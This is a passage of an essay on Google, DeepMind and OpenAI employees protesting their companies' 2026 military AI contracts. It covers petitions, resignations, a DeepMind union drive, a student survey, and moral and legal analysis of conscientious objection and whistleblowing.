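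The letter kept gaining signatures after OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and had nearly 900 by 10 March (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the agreement. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

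Turner guessed that Google would mind losing one star but not a hundred ordinary engineers, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean, and in March Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also spent his holiday writing a 25-page proposal for a body that would review military contracts. Google could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, passed the proposal to policy staff, and Turner says they never assessed it.

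On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web. The employees argued that secrecy would stop them from knowing how the Pentagon used their work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes them as writing that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. Google signed a deal allowing classified military use of its AI at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

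Google's contract with the Pentagon says that the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this wording does not bind the Pentagon. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android's security, resigned over the deal in June. Turner also left. Dean left in August, but Turner says no public information ties Dean's departure to the contract.

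In an article, Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, suggests several reasons why staff had more influence in 2018 than they do now. Technology companies have since laid off many people and hope that AI can replace some of the rest. Nolan says that Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. In 2018, Google also could not point to rivals that had already accepted the same terms.

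The protests still had some effect. Turner cites a *New York Times* report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because its staff had made it abandon Maven. Google also left a Pentagon drone-swarm programme in February 2026. It gave a lack of resources as the reason, but The Next Web cites company records that point to an internal ethics review. The earlier protests may have contributed to such a review, although there is no evidence that staff pressure caused this withdrawal.

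DeepMind's London staff are trying to form a union to end American and Israeli military use of Google's AI. Fortune reported in May that 98 percent backed the attempt in a vote of Communication Workers Union members there. The vote covered only members, so it is weak evidence of what other staff think. DeepMind declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. The company says it has acted in good faith throughout.

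According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially projects that would let armies automate killing. DeepMind answers that bargaining covers matters such as hours and holiday pay, not the company's choice of contracts. British law can force an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, but the two sides are free to agree on more.

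### What computer science students expect

The next generation of engineers may be less inclined to refuse. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, recruited through university departments, professors and Reddit. The researchers asked which companies they had applied to before asking how they felt about various uses of their labour, and asked them to explain any answers that seemed to conflict.

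Pay came first among the six job factors listed, and ethical concerns came last. About 65 percent of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had recently graduated, 48 percent had no concern about military use of their labour, and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. Among men, 58 percent had no concern, compared with 30 percent of other respondents.

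Some respondents said military work would be patriotic, and one called it an honour. Several of those with concerns said their view depended on the team, and that they would feel differently about making weapons directly. Across all the ethical issues in the survey, only 55 percent of respondents with a concern about a company they had applied to said they were now less likely to apply there. Others argued that someone else would take the job anyway, or that they could not be choosy about jobs.

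Respondents guessed that 17 percent of people in their field were concerned about military use, while 30 percent of respondents were concerned themselves. Abdalla and colleagues think this gap could matter to people organising protests, since workers who believe they are alone are less likely to speak up. But people who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than others, so 17 percent may be closer than 30 percent to the true figure for the field. The survey had only 90 respondents, so the percentages are rough.

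The survey also weakens Karp and Zamiska's complaint that young engineers have lost the will to serve. About half of the small group surveyed had no objection to military work, and many of the rest would probably take the job.

### What the theories ask of someone who objects

If duties come from consent, an employee owes the work she agreed to do. Refusing an assignment may break her contract, but less clearly if she had no reason to expect such work. Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October, joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. Google still had its weapons pledge when she joined. Protesting breaks no promise unless the employee signed one, and DeepMind's contracts contain a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Signing that ban is hard to treat as informed consent, because employees cannot know what they may need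 to criticise decades later.

Promises to keep particular secrets are narrower and usually binding. Turner published his proposal in a general form, but he withheld the details of a lunch with Dean and the full text of the petition, which he had told colleagues was not public. But if Simmons is right about promises to villains, a promise to hide a war crime would not be binding.

People can also bind themselves to refuse military work. In 2018, Dean, Hassabis and others pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that after Google signed the Pentagon deal, honesty required them to explain how staying fitted the pledge, give it up openly, or quit. They could answer that permitting a use is not the same as supporting it, and that nobody has shown that Google's models guide such weapons. Turner replies that Google chose not to know whether they do. He is right that they owed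 an explanation, because other people had relied on the pledge. But the pledge did not clearly require them to quit over a general-purpose model.

Fair play means that a dissenter should carry some other burden. American conscientious objectors in past drafts did civilian work, for example in hospitals. If no law requires engineers to do military work, Nadia owes the state no such substitute, but she may owe her colleagues one. If they have to write the targeting code she refuses to write, she could take over their night shifts or some of their dullest maintenance.

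Fairness also matters in protests. After Google announced the Pentagon deal, Liguori stopped working by taking a mix of sick leave and holiday. She was free to use her holiday as she liked. Using sick leave purely as a protest would be unfair to colleagues, though someone in distress about her work may really be ill. Protesters can also complain of unfairness, since colleagues who want the same result but will not sign leave others to take the risk. The fairness objection is strongest against leaking, because an employee who reveals secrets over a project she disagrees with benefits from the restraint of everyone else who disagrees with something and keeps quiet.

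If duties to the state or an employer come from membership, protest can count as loyalty. The laws in Plato's *Crito* tell Socrates to obey Athens or persuade it, and an open letter is an attempt to persuade. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that loyal members of an organisation tend to complain before they leave, because they still hope to improve it. By that standard, the 600 people who wrote to Pichai showed more attachment to Google than colleagues who quietly moved to a rival. An employee can also refuse an assignment and remain loyal if she explains why, as a relative might refuse to lie for the family without leaving it.

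When an engineer belongs to a community, it matters to whom she discloses its secrets. An American engineer who tells a congressional committee about unlawful surveillance is informing her own community's representatives. If she told a hostile government, she would be betraying that community, even if everything she said were true. Liguori owed the United States no loyalty, but an engineer in that position could still have a duty to keep her colleagues' confidences.

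A natural duty to support just institutions allows dissent within limits. Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified in a nearly just society if the injustice is clear and serious, ordinary appeals have failed, and there are not so many protests at once that respect for the law breaks down. Lawful protest need not meet these conditions, so the Google employees who wrote in protest were well within the limits. Rawls also defended refusing to fight in particular wars when their aims or conduct are unjust. An engineer who declines to work on a system for such a war is easier to defend than one who refuses to fight in it, because she breaks no law.

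The duty rules out secretly weakening the system. Martin Luther and others held that Christians must disobey a ruler whose commands conflict with God's but may not actively resist him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, an engineer may refuse to improve a targeting model, but if she stays and corrupts it, soldiers will rely on a model she has made unsafe, and the public will have no chance to judge her reasons.

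Leaking secrets is the hardest case for Rawls's theory of civil disobedience. Daniel Ellsberg worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon, and had access to a secret history of the Vietnam War. He first tried to persuade senators to make it public. In 1971 he gave most of it to newspapers, held back the volumes on diplomatic negotiations, and then surrendered to the authorities. A judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct. Ellsberg came close to meeting Rawls's standards because he tried ordinary appeals first, limited the harm and accepted the risk of prison. Someone who anonymously dumps a developer's military files online meets none of them.

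### What the law protects

In almost all of the United States, an employer can dismiss an engineer for refusing a task unless a contract or statute forbids it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate religious objections unless doing so would impose substantial costs. Federal guidance extends this requirement to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones, but not to political opinions.

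A 1981 Supreme Court case, *Thomas v. Review Board*, shows the value and limits of this protection. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel until his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He quit, and Indiana refused him unemployment benefits. Thomas had said that he could in good conscience make steel that might end up in weapons, but could not make the weapons themselves. The court accepted that he could draw the line there and ruled that Indiana had to pay him benefits, but the ruling did not give him his job back. Many engineers draw a similar line between a general AI model and a targeting system.

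American labour law also protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A demand for the right not to work on weapons is more clearly about working conditions than a demand that the company stop selling to the Pentagon. The law does not cover supervisors, so the directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter probably took a greater legal risk than the engineers did.

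Whistleblowers have some protection if they report to the right people. Federal law protects most employees of defence contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about lawbreaking or serious dangers to public safety in connection with a contract. California protects employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities or refuse to take part in them. These laws do little for employees who object to a lawful use. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. An employee who gives classified documents to a newspaper can go to prison.

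British law bars discrimination against employees for serious philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, so a committed pacifist at DeepMind would have a better claim than someone who opposes one contract. It also voids contract terms that would stop staff from reporting wrongdoing through protected channels. DeepMind's lifelong clause therefore could not stop an employee from reporting a crime to a regulator, but it could make her afraid to criticise the company in public. Liguori published her contract, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change the clause for existing staff.

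### Whether staff pressure lets an unelected few set defence policy

The argument from democratic control applies to staff as well as to companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said during the Anthropic dispute that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. A critic could object that nobody elected the roughly 1,000 people who had signed Google's April letter by early May, and that they were about half a percent of its workforce. Turner's strategy strengthens the objection, because he hoped that one irreplaceable scientist could change the company's mind.

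But if the staff had said nothing, Pichai, who was not elected either, would still have made the decision. He was free to reject their letter, and he did. The 2018 protest changed what Google sold, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. The Next Web reports that Palantir's Maven work has since grown to $13 billion. The employees were not defying a settled public decision either. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter warning AI companies that the Pentagon could use their technology to harm civilians as long as it had a plausible case that its conduct was lawful. One senator's office does not speak for Congress, but the letter shows that elected politicians were still arguing about the issue.

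The objection is weaker against an engineer who asks not to work on weapons than against employees who demand that their company refuse all military work. The engineer's company can still give the job to a willing colleague. The employees want to decide for their colleagues too, so they need more support than a letter signed by a small minority. A union that won a majority in a fair ballot would have a better claim to speak for the staff, though not for the voters.

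Staff could take control of defence policy from the government if they all stopped work at a company that the army could not replace. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", because their systems need continuous maintenance. If the army of an invaded country relied on one of those systems to shoot down missiles, a strike would also endanger its people. The strikers should then keep the air defences running, as striking nurses keep emergency wards open.
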